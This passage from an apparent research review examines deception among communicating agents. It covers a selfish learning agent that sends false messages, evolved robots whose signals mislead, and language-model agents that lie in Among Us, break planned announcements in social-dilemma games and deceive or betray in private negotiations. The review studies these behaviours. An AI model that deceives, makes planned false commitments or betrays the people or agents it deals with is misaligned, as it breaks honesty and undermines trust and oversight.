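| Stage | Whole grid | Right half | Reaching goals |
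|---|---|---|---|
| Team alone | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Selfish agent joins but cannot send messages | 58.6; 45.5 | 47.5; 27.6 | 28.0; 17.8 |
| Selfish agent joins and sends messages | 45.6; 103.7 | 34.8; 90.9 | 8.9; 37.7 |
| Team retrains | 60.8; 32.9 | 50.8; 10.4 | 27.1; 5.6 |

The selfish agent earned 128%, 229% and 112% more reward in the three tasks when it could send messages. Compared with the original team, the other agents lost about a third of their reward in the two exploration tasks and more than two thirds in the other task.

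To interpret the messages, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate program to reconstruct a cooperative agent's view from its message. The program produced accurate pictures from the team's messages but false ones from the selfish agent's, and in the exploration tasks the other agents formed a wrong idea of which cells were already covered. Because the team had earlier used the messages honestly, it is reasonable to call the selfish agent's learned signals lies.

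The selfish agent lied because false messages raised its own rewards in tasks where it competed with the others for the same cells. When walls separated it from them and removed that competition, sending messages made no difference to the rewards. The agent ignored the team's rewards, but nobody had programmed it to harm the team.

It had more help than most liars get, though. Its learning followed the rule

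g = E[ Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) · A ].

Here g is the direction in which the selfish agent adjusts its network, πⱼ(aⱼ | z) is the probability that agent j takes action aⱼ given what all the agents observe, and A is how much better the selfish agent did than expected. The symbol ∇ gives the effect of a small change in the selfish agent's network on each probability, E is an average over many rounds, and the sum covers every agent. In effect, the selfish agent could calculate how changing its message would alter each teammate's next move, which a person could do only with access to the listeners' thoughts.

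The listeners also couldn't adapt until Blumenkamp and Prorok trained them again with the selfish agent present. The team then recovered most of its loss, though its reward stayed about 9% below the original when exploring the whole grid. The selfish agent ended up with less than it had earned when it couldn't send messages. Its lies may have backfired, or the retrained team may have become better at reaching the cells first. The selfish agent was not trained again in turn, so the experiment doesn't show who would win a longer contest. Blumenkamp and Prorok leave it to later work to train both sides together.

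### Robots that evolved their signals

Evolution can also produce signals, with selection across generations replacing learning by each agent. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated groups of ten robots in a square arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glow red, and a robot can tell them apart only up close. It gains a point for each moment at the food and loses one for each moment at the poison. It can also switch on a blue light that the others see. Using the light loses it no points, but only eight robots fit around the food, so a robot that attracts others may lose its place.

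A robot's behaviour depends on 30 numbers, its genes, which start out random. Floreano and colleagues selected the best fifth of the robots, mixed and mutated their genes to make the next generation, and repeated this 500 times. They varied whether the robots in a group were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether they selected the best individuals or the best groups. They ran 20 separate populations for each combination and compared the results with those of robots that had no blue light.

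| | Best groups reproduce | Best individuals reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Identical robots | honest signals, more food | honest signals, more food |
| Unrelated robots | honest signals, more food | misleading signals, less food |

When identical robots evolved through group selection, they lit up near the food in 12 of the 20 populations and near the poison in the other 8. Other robots learned to approach the light when it marked food and almost always to avoid it when it marked poison. Populations that marked the food scored higher, averaging 260 compared with 197, but no population switched codes in the last 200 generations. Any robot that changed its signal or its response alone would have been misunderstood.

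When the robots were unrelated and the best individuals reproduced, they tended to light up far from the food. The others still approached the light in 17 of the 20 populations, and the groups collected less food than groups without lights.

A scout heard only by a rival could never give her signals a meaning, so it isn't obvious why competing robots would respond to one another's lights. Floreano and colleagues think the lights first acquired meaning by accident. The early robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food, they gathered around it, so more of the light came from there. Robots that followed the light found food sooner, and evolution favoured them. A robot could gain by lighting up away from food only after others had begun to follow the light. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, as we would expect if the light was becoming a poorer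 guide.

### Why some information always leaked

*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) tested this explanation with unrelated robots and individual selection. In one experiment the robots had to flash at random half the time, and in the other their use of the light could evolve.

To measure how much the light revealed, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them by brightness. They recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest, and so on, until the robot reached it. If these shares are p₁ to p₄, the information is

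I = (H_max − H) / H_max, where H = −Σ p log p,

and H_max is the value of H when all four shares are 25%. I is 0 if brightness has no connection with the food's direction and 1 if it predicts the direction perfectly. For example, if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time, I would be 0.12.

When the robots could control their lights, information rose to a peak of about 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell sharply until about generation 46. From generation 52 on, they lit up less near the food than near the poison. But the information never reached zero, and the robots were still slightly attracted to blue light after 500 generations.

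Mitri and colleagues attribute this to a shrinking reward for secrecy. When light is a good guide to food, other robots follow it closely, so a robot that shines beside the food soon has company and loses feeding time. Evolution then favours robots that shine less. As they spread, light becomes a worse guide, the others pay less attention to it, and a robot that still shines near food loses very little. Mutation keeps producing robots that shine, and the population settles where the remaining selection for darkness just offsets the new mutations.

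Of the robots in the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light instead of approaching it. This account would suggest that much variation, but the more direct evidence for it is weaker. Mitri and colleagues expected the pressure to hide to be strongest when robots were most attracted to light, but the correlation between the two averaged only 0.13 and was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

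In a further run, they also cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its value halfway through. If mutation alone maintained the information in the robots' light, that information should then have decreased. The robots lit up a third less often near the food, but the light revealed just as much, because robots with fewer harmful mutations found the food more reliably and crowded around it more.

That crowding makes secrecy difficult. Suppose a robot spends 80% of its time around the food, which takes up 2.4% of the floor. It lights up for 10% of its time there and 50% of its time elsewhere. The light is still more than 30 times as dense around the food as in the rest of the arena. To hide the food completely, the robots would have to stay almost dark beside it or stop gathering there. A scout has the same problem if rivals can learn from her movements what she conceals in her radio messages.

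### When agents inform, hide or mislead

The table compares the conditions that led to each outcome.

| Outcome | Agents | How the listeners' success affects the speaker | Could the listeners adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest signals | Identical robots, or unrelated robots under group selection | Helps the genes behind its signals to spread | Yes |
| Honest signals at a cost | Predators overheard by prey | Partner's success helps, prey's success hurts | Yes |
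| Less communication as conflict grows | Speaker and listener on the circle | Helps less as the angle widens | Yes |
| Less information, some misleading signals | Unrelated robots under individual selection | Hurts | Yes |
| Misleading signals | Selfish agent in a trained team | Hurts when they compete | Not until retraining |

Shared interests produced honest signals most reliably. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* draws the same general conclusion about robot groups, linking better performance to a closer match between each robot's interest and the group's welfare. Competition alone doesn't determine whether agents hide or mislead. Misleading signals worked when listeners had learned to trust a signal, from honest teammates or an accidental clue, and had not yet unlearned it. The selfish agent lost its advantage once its teammates retrained, and the evolved robots paid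 less attention to blue light as it became less informative. Deception may therefore be temporary among agents that keep adapting, giving way to signals that reveal little and that listeners largely ignore.

Only the predators faced the scout's problem of informing a teammate and a rival with the same message. Under Farrell and Gibbons's conditions, a predator should keep signalling if its partner's knowledge helps it more than the prey's knowledge hurts it. The peak rewards suggest it does, because predators whose messages were overheard scored almost 20 points more than silent ones. Averaged over training, they had no such advantage. An experimenter could settle this by training predators that can learn to stay silent and varying how well the prey can escape.

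## Do language-model agents lie in open discussion, and does it help them?

Language-model agents lie to each other when a game rewards it, but how often they lie varies greatly with the game, the model and the instructions. When every player lied, they gained nothing from it. Agents told to deceive in private negotiations won more games. It is less clear whether lying helps in open discussion, partly because the largest study of it recorded few plain lies.

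A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. It becomes an agent when another program gives it a description of a situation, prompts it for an action and carries out that action. The robots and predators had to invent their signals, but these agents use English from the start. Their words have agreed meanings, so an experimenter can check their statements against the facts.

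### Talking in front of an impostor

Hidden-role games are a popular test because everyone talks on one channel, some of the speakers are enemies, and the discussion ends in a vote. In Among Us, most players are crewmates, who complete small tasks around a map. The rest are impostors, who secretly kill crewmates. When someone finds a body, the survivors meet, talk and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win once there are as many of them as crewmates.

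With three crewmates and one impostor, the impostor has to get rid of two crewmates. It can kill both, or kill one and persuade the others to eject an innocent player. It wants to sound like a crewmate, but whatever it tells one crewmate reaches all of them, including anyone who saw where it really was.

In an early text version of the game, *AMONGAGENTS* (2024), language models followed the rules but needed better strategies for deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) extended that version in *Among Us* and tested 18 models. They rated the models' skill at deception with an Elo score, which is based on game results, as in chess. In a post about the work, they suggest that the most advanced models win more because they are better at deceiving, not at detecting deception. But an impostor also has to choose its victims well and avoid witnesses, so a rating based on results can't show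 how much of its success comes from talk.

### Vague talk in 1,100 games

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, examined what the agents said. They ran 1,100 text-only games of Among Us with four to eight players, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors. Llama 3.2, an open model that Meta released in 2024, played every role. Each meeting had three rounds of discussion before the vote.

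Another language model, Google's Gemini, then sorted what the agents had said by type of deception:

| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened" | 91.2% |
| Plain lie | Claiming to have been in Medbay throughout, after a killing in Electrical | 2.2% |
| Withholding | "I finished my tasks quickly", with no mention of a killing nearby | 0.7% |
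| Missing or unclear | A statement that breaks off | 6.0% |

Ambiguous statements were more common in games with more ejections, with a correlation of about 0.56. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as impostors becoming more evasive under social pressure as suspicion grows. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more statements of every kind. To show an effect of pressure, they would need to find that a growing share of impostors' statements were ambiguous. Their other evidence is no stronger. Shortly before an ejection, impostors asserted facts in 1.2% of their statements, compared with 1.7% overall.

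Deception did not predict winning. Ambiguity made up 93.4% of the labelled statements in winning games and 90.5% in losing ones, while plain lies made up 1.7% and 2.3%. These differences could easily arise by chance. In a statistical model of who won, an extra ambiguous statement left the odds of victory unchanged. An extra lie multiplied the odds by 0.82, but the estimate was too uncertain to show that lying had any effect. The crewmates' chances depended mainly on how many impostors they faced and how many players they ejected, and the amount of talk made almost no difference.

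These games are better evidence about ambiguity than about lies. The agents told so few plain lies that even 1,100 games were unlikely to show whether lying helped. Impostors also won most games, so many of them may not have needed to persuade anyone.

### Did safety training make the impostors vague?

Milkowski and Weninger suggest that the impostors avoided plain lies because of safety training, in which developers reward a model for helpful and harmless answers. Such training penalizes open falsehoods but may not penalize vagueness, and may even encourage it. Milkowski and Weninger did not test this explanation, and several findings suggest that it is incomplete.

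The crewmates talked in much the same way as the impostors. When Gemini sorted the statements by function, it classed 99.3% of the crewmates' statements and 98.1% of the impostors' as attempts to get others to do something. A suggestion such as "Let's all check Electrical next" is neither true nor false, so an agent that speaks almost entirely in suggestions will rarely lie, whatever its training has taught it about lying. Milkowski and Weninger also list no category for honest speech, and their comparison of the two roles includes crewmates, who had no crime to hide. Some of the 91.2% may therefore be vague without being deceptive.

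Other models seem to lie more openly in the same game. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a collection of Among Us statements by seven models, sorted by the speaker's role and whether the statement was false. The collection leaves out misleading statements that assert nothing false. Its compilers had to manufacture all 1,616 crewmate lies because crewmates rarely lied on their own. The paper reports no such difficulty with impostors.

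Instructions can also make models deceive much more often. In the board game used in *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one sentence advising agents to deceive when necessary raised the share of negotiations in which they did so from 21% to 83%. Safety training may still make models more honest when nothing in the situation favours a lie.

Limited ability could explain the vagueness too. A convincing alibi has to fit what every listener has seen, and Llama 3.2 is weaker than the leading models of 2026. A better test would compare the same model in the same games before and after its safety training. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) offers another starting point, since agents that learn from rewards could abandon ambiguity if plain lies won more games.

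### Plans, announcements and actions

An announcement of what an agent will do is easier to check than an alibi, because the agent's next action shows whether it kept its word. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. Each round, every agent wrote a private plan. The agents then made public announcements in turn, each hearing the ones before it, and chose their actions in private. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The study used three models and repeated every combination of game and group 20 times.

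The table covers groups in which all five agents used the same model. The first number in each cell is the percentage of announcements that agents broke. The second is the percentage of those that the agent had already planned to break.

| Game | The agents' problem | GPT-5.2 | Llama-4-Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared restaurant bill | An expensive dish raises everyone's bill | 97; 100 | 98; 100 | 27; 98 |
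| Crowded bar | Going earns 10 if at most two go, and −5 otherwise | 49; 32 | 99; 100 | 37; 74 |
| Shared lake | All the fish are lost if the total catch is too large | 74; 54 | 10; 28 | 54; 89 |
| Volunteering | If nobody volunteers, everyone loses 5 | 29; 4 | 66; 87 | 62; 44 |
| Shared pool | A token given earns the group 1.5 but its giver only 0.3 | 26; 92 | 88; 95 | 20; 92 |
| Weakest link | Everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort | 15; 76 | 25; 75 | 0; none broken |

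Overall, the agents broke 49% of their announcements, and they had privately planned 79% of those breaks. In their abstract, Shi and colleagues report that more than 96% of breaks were planned for both GPT-5.2 and Llama in the restaurant and the bar. Their detailed results support this except for GPT-5.2 in the bar, where the figure is 32%.

A broken announcement is a lie by the test of agreed meaning only if the agent planned to break it. An agent that announces "I will volunteer" and means it has a good reason to change its mind if it then hears two others make the same offer. This may be why so few of GPT-5.2's broken announcements in the volunteering game were planned lies.

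Each model's honesty depended on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in the weakest-link game, where all five agents do best by making the same high effort and so have good reason to announce it truthfully. It broke 62% of its announcements in the volunteering game, where each agent is better off if another volunteers.

### What the false announcements earned

In the restaurant, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and adds 8 to the bill, while the cheap one gives 5 and adds 2. A diner who switches from cheap to expensive gains 5 in enjoyment and pays 6/5 = 1.2 more, a net gain of 3.8 whatever the others order. But each diner ends up with 2 if all five order the expensive dish, compared with 3 if they all order the cheap one.

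GPT-5.2 agents almost always announced "cheap" and ordered "expensive". They earned exactly 2 each, the same as if none had spoken. Because they all made the same announcement, it carried no information, as in a pooling equilibrium.

The Claude agents also all lied in the first round, but they broke only 6% of their announcements in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. They kept ordering the expensive dish, mostly admitted it in advance, and still earned 2. In the shared pool, GPT-5.2 agents broke 97% of their announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, when they contributed almost nothing and announced as much. The agents in these groups seem to have stopped bothering to lie once the others expected it.

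In the restaurant game, Llama agents announced "expensive" but ordered "cheap", and earned 2.99 each, almost the best result the group could achieve. The announcements were lies because they contradicted the agents' private plans, but they hardly count as deception because the liars gained nothing from them. The agents gave each other an average trust rating of 1.07 out of 5, even though they cooperated in nearly every round. In the bar game, they said they were going and then stayed home, so they averaged about 0 when two of them could have earned 10 each.

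### When different models share a table

False announcements mattered more when Shi and colleagues mixed the models. A single Llama agent dining with four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and the Claude agents earned 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. Letting the Llama agent hear everyone else before speaking lowered its earnings further, to 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. Mixtures of GPT-5.2 and Claude showed almost no gap, because both ordered the expensive dish and earned about 2.

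Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to Llama taking "cheap" as a commitment and ordering cheap in return, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk. The payoffs partly fit this explanation. If the four others always order the expensive dish, a Llama agent that orders cheap in a share p of rounds earns 2 − 3.8p, and each of the others earns 2 + 1.2p. Both payoffs in the Claude group imply a p of about 52%, and both in the GPT-5.2 group imply about 31%.

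But in the all-Llama groups, the agents ordered cheap after hearing everyone announce "expensive", so they were not simply doing what they heard. The explanation also does not predict the result for two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents, where the Llama agents earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than the others. An experimenter could test the explanation by replacing the other agents' announcements with fixed ones and seeing whether Llama's orders changed.

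The earnings gaps between models also depend on the game. In the bar game, one Claude agent among four Llama agents earned at least 7 points more per round than they did. The Llama agents usually stayed at home, so the Claude agent could go alone and score well without reducing their earnings. A large gap in earnings therefore does not always mean that one model has exploited another.

### Negotiating in private

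O'Neill and colleagues had agents talk in private instead. In their game, based on the board game Risk, four players fight over 12 territories. Each player has a secret objective to control two particular regions, and sees only the territories it holds or borders. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent. The game does not enforce the deals players make.

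O'Neill and colleagues tested six models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families. They gave one player an extra instruction and compared its results with those of ordinary agents from the same 162 starting positions.

| Extra instruction or rule | Games won | Negotiations with deception | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| No negotiation allowed | 12.3% | none possible | none possible |
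| Keep to one partner | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% |
| Propose deals in your own favour | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Ask opponents for troops | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |

The instruction to deceive raised the number of wins from 36 to 53. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because O'Neill and colleagues changed the agents' behaviour and measured the result. But it doesn't show that deception was the best way to win, since agents that asked for troops won 50 games with hardly any more deception than usual. The instruction also told agents to convince others that helping the speaker was in the listeners' own interest, so some of the gain may have come from better persuasion. The opponents also hadn't been warned that they were dealing with a deceiver.

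Agents that deceived their opponents more often did not always break more deals, since an agent can keep its promises while hiding why it made them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, deceived in 31% of its negotiations, compared with 20% for the ordinary mix of models in the same games, but it also kept 78% of its agreements, compared with 70% for the mix.

O'Neill and colleagues describe a game that shows how private conversation can help deception. The yellow player hid from the blue player that their objectives conflicted, and made alliances with both blue and green. Later it persuaded blue to attack green. Blue then betrayed yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive blue, collected more troops from it, and finally betrayed it to win on turn 17. If all these conversations had been public, green would have heard the plan to attack it.

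The classic example of private negotiation is Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances. In 2022 Meta's Cicero reached human-level play by combining a language model with strategic planning. O'Neill and colleagues argue that planning ability matters more in Diplomacy than coordination between agents, so a program's victories there are weak evidence of how well it negotiates or lies.

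Deception raised wins in the board game, where agents talked privately, but didn't predict wins in Among Us, where they talked publicly. Privacy helps a liar because bystanders can't contradict what they don't hear, but it may not explain the different results, since the studies also used different games, models and methods. O'Neill and colleagues didn't test public talk, though they propose doing so. They could learn much more by playing their own game from the same starting positions with every message public.

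### The friendly lie

A loyal player sometimes has a reason to lie as well. In Mafia, the mafia members know each other and secretly kill one player each night. A loyal player called the Detective secretly learns each night whether one chosen player is in the mafia. By day, everyone talks and votes on whom to eliminate. *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios* (Fritzen, Forney and colleagues, 2026) notes that an ordinary loyal player may falsely claim to be the Detective to give the real one time to gather information.

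Suppose there are two mafia members, one Detective and four ordinary townspeople. If the mafia choose a victim at random from the five loyal players, the Detective has a 20% chance of dying that night. If a townsperson falsely claims to be the Detective and the mafia believe her, they will kill her instead. The town loses one player either way, but the lie protects the real Detective, who is its best source of information.

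The other townspeople also hear the claim and trust the wrong player. If she accuses someone to make her story convincing, they may eliminate an innocent person. She can reduce this danger by claiming to be the Detective without reporting any findings. The real Detective knows at once that she is lying but not why, so he may take her for a mafia member and waste a night investigating her.

Like the scout who broadcasts "south", she lies to everyone, but she deceives only her enemies, the mafia. She wants to change their choice of victim.

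Mafia members may also claim to be the Detective to avoid elimination. Fritzen and colleagues observe that claiming a role doesn't change anyone's role, so listeners should ask which players would have a motive to make the claim. Suppose the Detective would make it on the first day with probability 30%, each townsperson with probability 10% and each mafia member with probability 30%. With one Detective, four townspeople and two mafia members, the expected number of claims is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.3. A player who makes the claim is therefore the Detective with probability 0.3/1.3, or 23%, and a mafia member with probability 0.6/1.3, or 46%. The chance that any given player was in the mafia was 29% before the claim, so under these assumptions the claim should make listeners more suspicious of the player who makes it.

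Fritzen and colleagues propose a method for planning in such games but report no experiments. In their model, false information about a fact reaches every other agent that later investigates it, so a liar misinforms its allies as well as its enemies. Little is known about whether language models tell friendly lies without prompting. The crewmates in *Telling FIBS* rarely lied, but the basic version of Among Us gives them no special role to protect.

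### Who decides what counts as a lie?

The rates in these studies can't be compared directly. Milkowski and Weninger report a share of labelled statements, O'Neill and colleagues a share of negotiations, and Shi and colleagues a share of announcements. The studies also differ in what they count as deception. GPT-5.2, which judged the negotiations for O'Neill and colleagues, was told to include hiding one's intentions in bad faith, which could cover much of what happens in any hard bargain.

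The check on Gemini's labels for the Among Us games was weak. Two people and Gemini each labelled the same 50 statements. If plain lies were as common in that sample as they were overall (2.2%), it contained only about one, too few to show much about whether Gemini recognizes a lie. Gemini agreed with the people 86% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 73% of the time. But if ambiguity was also as common in the sample as in the full results, a coder who called every statement ambiguous would have matched Gemini's labels about 91% of the time.

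*Telling FIBS* uses a stricter procedure. A language model that has access to what the speaker knew judges each statement twice, and the compilers keep the statement only if the verdicts match. This produces cleaner examples but excludes the difficult cases, so nobody can use the collection to estimate how often agents lie. The procedure could also identify friendly lies, because it records the speaker's role separately from whether the statement is true. Shi and colleagues avoid judges by comparing recorded plans, announcements and actions.

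Transcripts also don't capture nonverbal deception, such as pretending to work on a task. *Lies We Can See* (2026) introduces a 3D version of Among Us, built in Minecraft, in which agents see the game as images and can mislead each other through movement and actions as well as speech.

### Does a private plan show intent?

Shi and colleagues describe a model's private plan to announce "cheap" and order "expensive" as self-reported, because the text a model writes may not reflect the process that produces its choice.

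The procedure may also have encouraged consistent lying. The instructions for the private plan asked each agent separately what it would do and what it would announce, which suggests that the two might differ. The agent then saw its plan before the announcement and again before the final choice. A model that tends to continue what it has already written would follow that plan even if it began as little more than a guess. The 79% is therefore good evidence that the broken announcements matched a written plan, but weaker evidence that the plan caused them.

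The private reasons in the board game raise a similar problem. An agent told to deceive may more readily describe its moves as deceptive, and GPT-5.2 relied on those descriptions. Part of the rise from 21% to 83% could therefore come from franker descriptions, but these could not explain the extra victories.

Language models allow a better test than people do, because an experimenter can replay the same moment with one fact changed. Suppose an agent announces "cheap" while planning to order "expensive". As Ward and colleagues' definition suggests, the experimenter could replay the round after telling the agent that the others have already placed their orders and can't change them. If the agent now tells the truth, it probably lied to influence them. If it still announces "cheap", the lie may be only a habit.

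### From games to other tasks

A model that lies as an impostor may simply be playing its part well, so its lies don't necessarily show that it would lie outside the game. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso defend the game as a test because many other evaluations force a situation or a persona on the model and make it lie under pressure. They report that their prompts give only the rules and each player's objective, and never tell the model to lie. But an impostor that told the whole truth would lose, so the rules make the need for deception almost as clear as an instruction would.

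O'Neill and colleagues found that a harmless-looking game was enough to get models to deceive and betray, which they would refuse to do if asked directly. A model's refusal in conversation is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave when it has a goal and rivals it can talk to. A deployed agent that negotiates a price has both. But it may also have instructions to be honest and a user who is responsible for its promises, and the games include neither. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

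Some of these results will also go out of date sooner than others. The finding most likely to be out of date is that impostors are vague and gain nothing from it, because it comes from a single 2024 model, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that stronger models deceive better. The models in the other studies also have successors, so the exact rates for GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 may no longer describe current systems. The finding that lying depends on incentives should last longer, because it appeared in three models from different companies and follows from the payoffs. An agent that pursues its own score has no reason to lie about its effort when everyone wants to match it, but it has a strong reason to lie about its order when somebody else will share the bill.

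## Which features of a channel limit what a liar can do?

A channel can stop a speaker from telling different listeners different things, or from impersonating someone, and still let her lie. Lying becomes hard only about things that listeners can check. Designers can choose these features, and who hears the message, more or less separately.

| Feature | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
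| Only chosen listeners hear the message | Rivals using true information | Telling each listener a different story |
| Everyone hears the same message | Inconsistent messages | A lie told to everyone |
| The sender signs the message | Speaking in another's name, or altering a message while passing it on | Lies under the speaker's own name |
| Listeners can check the content | Lies about whatever they can check | Other lies, withholding and misleading truths |

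### Three generals and one traitor

Distributed computing is the study of computers that have to act together even when some of them fail. A faulty computer may send one value to one neighbour and a different value to another. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described this kind of failure as treason in an army. Several generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends the others, his lieutenants, an order to attack or retreat. Some generals are traitors, and the commander may be one of them. The loyal generals need a procedure that guarantees two things, whatever the traitors do:

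1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose one lieutenant, Anna, receives the order "attack" and asks the other, Ben, what he received. He replies "retreat". Ben may be a traitor who is misreporting a loyal commander's order, in which case the second condition requires Anna to attack. Or the commander may be a traitor who told Ben to retreat. Anna sees the same messages in both cases, so she has to attack in both.

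But if the commander is the traitor, Ben is in the same position as Anna. He received "retreat" and hears that she received "attack", so by the same reasoning he has to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things, which breaks the first condition. Asking more questions doesn't help them if the traitor keeps to his story.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander ordered, and each then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant hears the true order twice and a false one once, so he follows the true order. If the commander is the traitor and sends "attack", "attack" and "retreat", all three lieutenants are loyal, so they hear the same three orders and all attack.

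In general, the loyal generals can cope with m traitors only if there are at least 3m + 1 generals in total. For example, six generals can't cope with two traitors, because if they could, three generals could cope with one, which is impossible. Each of the three would play the parts of two of the six, so a single traitor would control only two parts and the procedure would still work. Lamport and colleagues show that the same bound holds even if the generals only need to attack within ten minutes of one another.

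Their procedure for more traitors repeats the exchange, with lieutenants reporting what other lieutenants reported. The number of messages grows quickly. The last round alone takes 6 messages with four generals and one traitor, 120 with seven generals and two traitors, and 3,024 with ten generals and three traitors.

### What signatures add

Ben could confuse Anna because she had only his word for what the commander had told him. A digital signature solves this problem. It is a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message and anyone can check.

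Suppose the commander signs his orders and the lieutenants show each other what they received. If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Ben is a traitor, Ben can't forge a signed order to retreat, so Anna attacks. If the commander is the traitor and has signed orders both to attack and to retreat, Anna and Ben each end up holding both. They now know he is a traitor and can apply a rule they agreed on earlier, such as retreating whenever the orders conflict. Three generals are therefore enough to cope with one traitor. With signatures, the problem has a solution for any number of generals and traitors.

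More traitors require more rounds of forwarding. A traitorous commander could give a second signed order to a traitorous lieutenant, who might show it to only one loyal lieutenant at the last moment. That lieutenant needs another round to pass it on. The procedure for m traitors allows enough rounds that any order arriving in the last one must already have been signed by a loyal lieutenant, who will have sent it to everyone else.

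A signature also doesn't show when an order applies. A traitor who has kept yesterday's signed "attack" order can present it again today, so Lamport and colleagues recommend numbering the messages. A traitorous commander can still sign a single disastrous order and send it to everyone. The procedure is designed to make the loyal lieutenants obey the same order, so they will all carry it out.

### When everyone hears the same words

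If the commander had to shout his order so that both lieutenants heard it, neither would need to ask the other what it was. A broadcast that everyone hears identically prevents inconsistent messages, with no need for signatures or a large loyal majority. How much this helps depends on what the listeners need. Two drivers who want to meet and don't care where will meet if they both go where the speaker says, even if she is an enemy. But if they want to find a depot, an enemy can send them both to the wrong site.

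When two audiences hear a message together, the second can change whether the speaker wants to lie, through discipline or subversion, but she can still lie. Shi and colleagues' language-model agents often didn't do what they had announced to the whole group.

Engineers also can't assume that a shared channel delivers the same message to everyone. Lamport and colleagues consider connecting several processors to one wire so that they all read the same input. A faulty device could put a borderline voltage on the wire, which some processors would read as 0 and others as 1. The processors would then have to compare readings, so they would face the generals' problem again. Even if they agreed on a value, it might be meaningless. For important inputs, Lamport and colleagues recommend using several separate devices, such as extra radars. Similarly, a listener could compare reports from several independent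 scouts.

### Enemies who can talk like everyone else

The game Mafia can be used to measure the value of public talk when nobody can check what anyone says. In *Mafia* (2008), Braverman, Etesami and Mossel analysed a game with R players, M of them in the mafia and the rest citizens. The group votes to eliminate a player each day, the mafia kill a player each night, and each vote reveals whether the eliminated player was in the mafia. The first version they analysed has no Detective.

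In the game Mafia, the citizens can do no better than eliminate someone at random. Mafia members know everything a citizen knows, so they can copy whatever the citizens agree to say or do. If they all behave like citizens until they have a majority, the discussion can't reveal who they are. This argument assumes that citizens have no observations to report and that nobody gives themselves away by blushing. The first assumption can fail in Among Us, where a crewmate may have seen an impostor near the body.

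Talk still helps the citizens keep the vote random. If they voted separately, the mafia could concentrate its own votes on one citizen. Instead, every player announces a number at the same moment, and the sum determines whom to eliminate. With seven players, for example, each names a number from 0 to 6. They divide the total by 7, add 1 to the remainder, and vote for the player with that number. The result is random as long as at least one player picks at random, and a citizen majority can enforce it.

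The announcements have to be simultaneous, because otherwise a mafia member who speaks last can choose which player to eliminate. If the first six numbers add up to 16, for example, she can say "2" to make the total 18 and eliminate player 5. Players who can't speak at the same moment can use a cryptographic commitment. Each player first sends data that fix her number without revealing it, and she reveals the number only after everyone has sent their data.

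### Why a small mafia is enough

Braverman and colleagues prove that when both sides play this way, the mafia and the citizens have comparable chances of winning if the number of mafia members is around the square root of the total number of players. In their simulations, the mafia had an even chance at about 0.64 times that square root, which is roughly 6 members among 100 players, or 64 among 10,000.

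A random vote removes mafia members and citizens in proportion to their numbers, but the mafia kills only citizens at night, so its share of the players grows. *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (Migdał, 2010) approximates the average number of mafia members as proportional to the square root of the number of players left. If 100 of 10,000 players are in the mafia, about 50 are left when 2,500 players remain, and about 10 when 100 remain. Their share has then risen from 1% to 10%, and it approaches half among the last few players. With the same 10,000 players, a mafia of 1,000 would reach half when about 400 players remained, and a mafia of 10 would be down to one member when 100 remained.

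To turn this into a proof, Braverman and colleagues follow the quantity

X = M(M − 1) / R,

where M and R are the current numbers. After one day and one night, R has fallen by 2, and M has fallen by 1 with probability M/R. The average of the new X is

(M/R) · (M − 1)(M − 2)/(R − 2) + ((R − M)/R) · M(M − 1)/(R − 2) = M(M − 1)/R,

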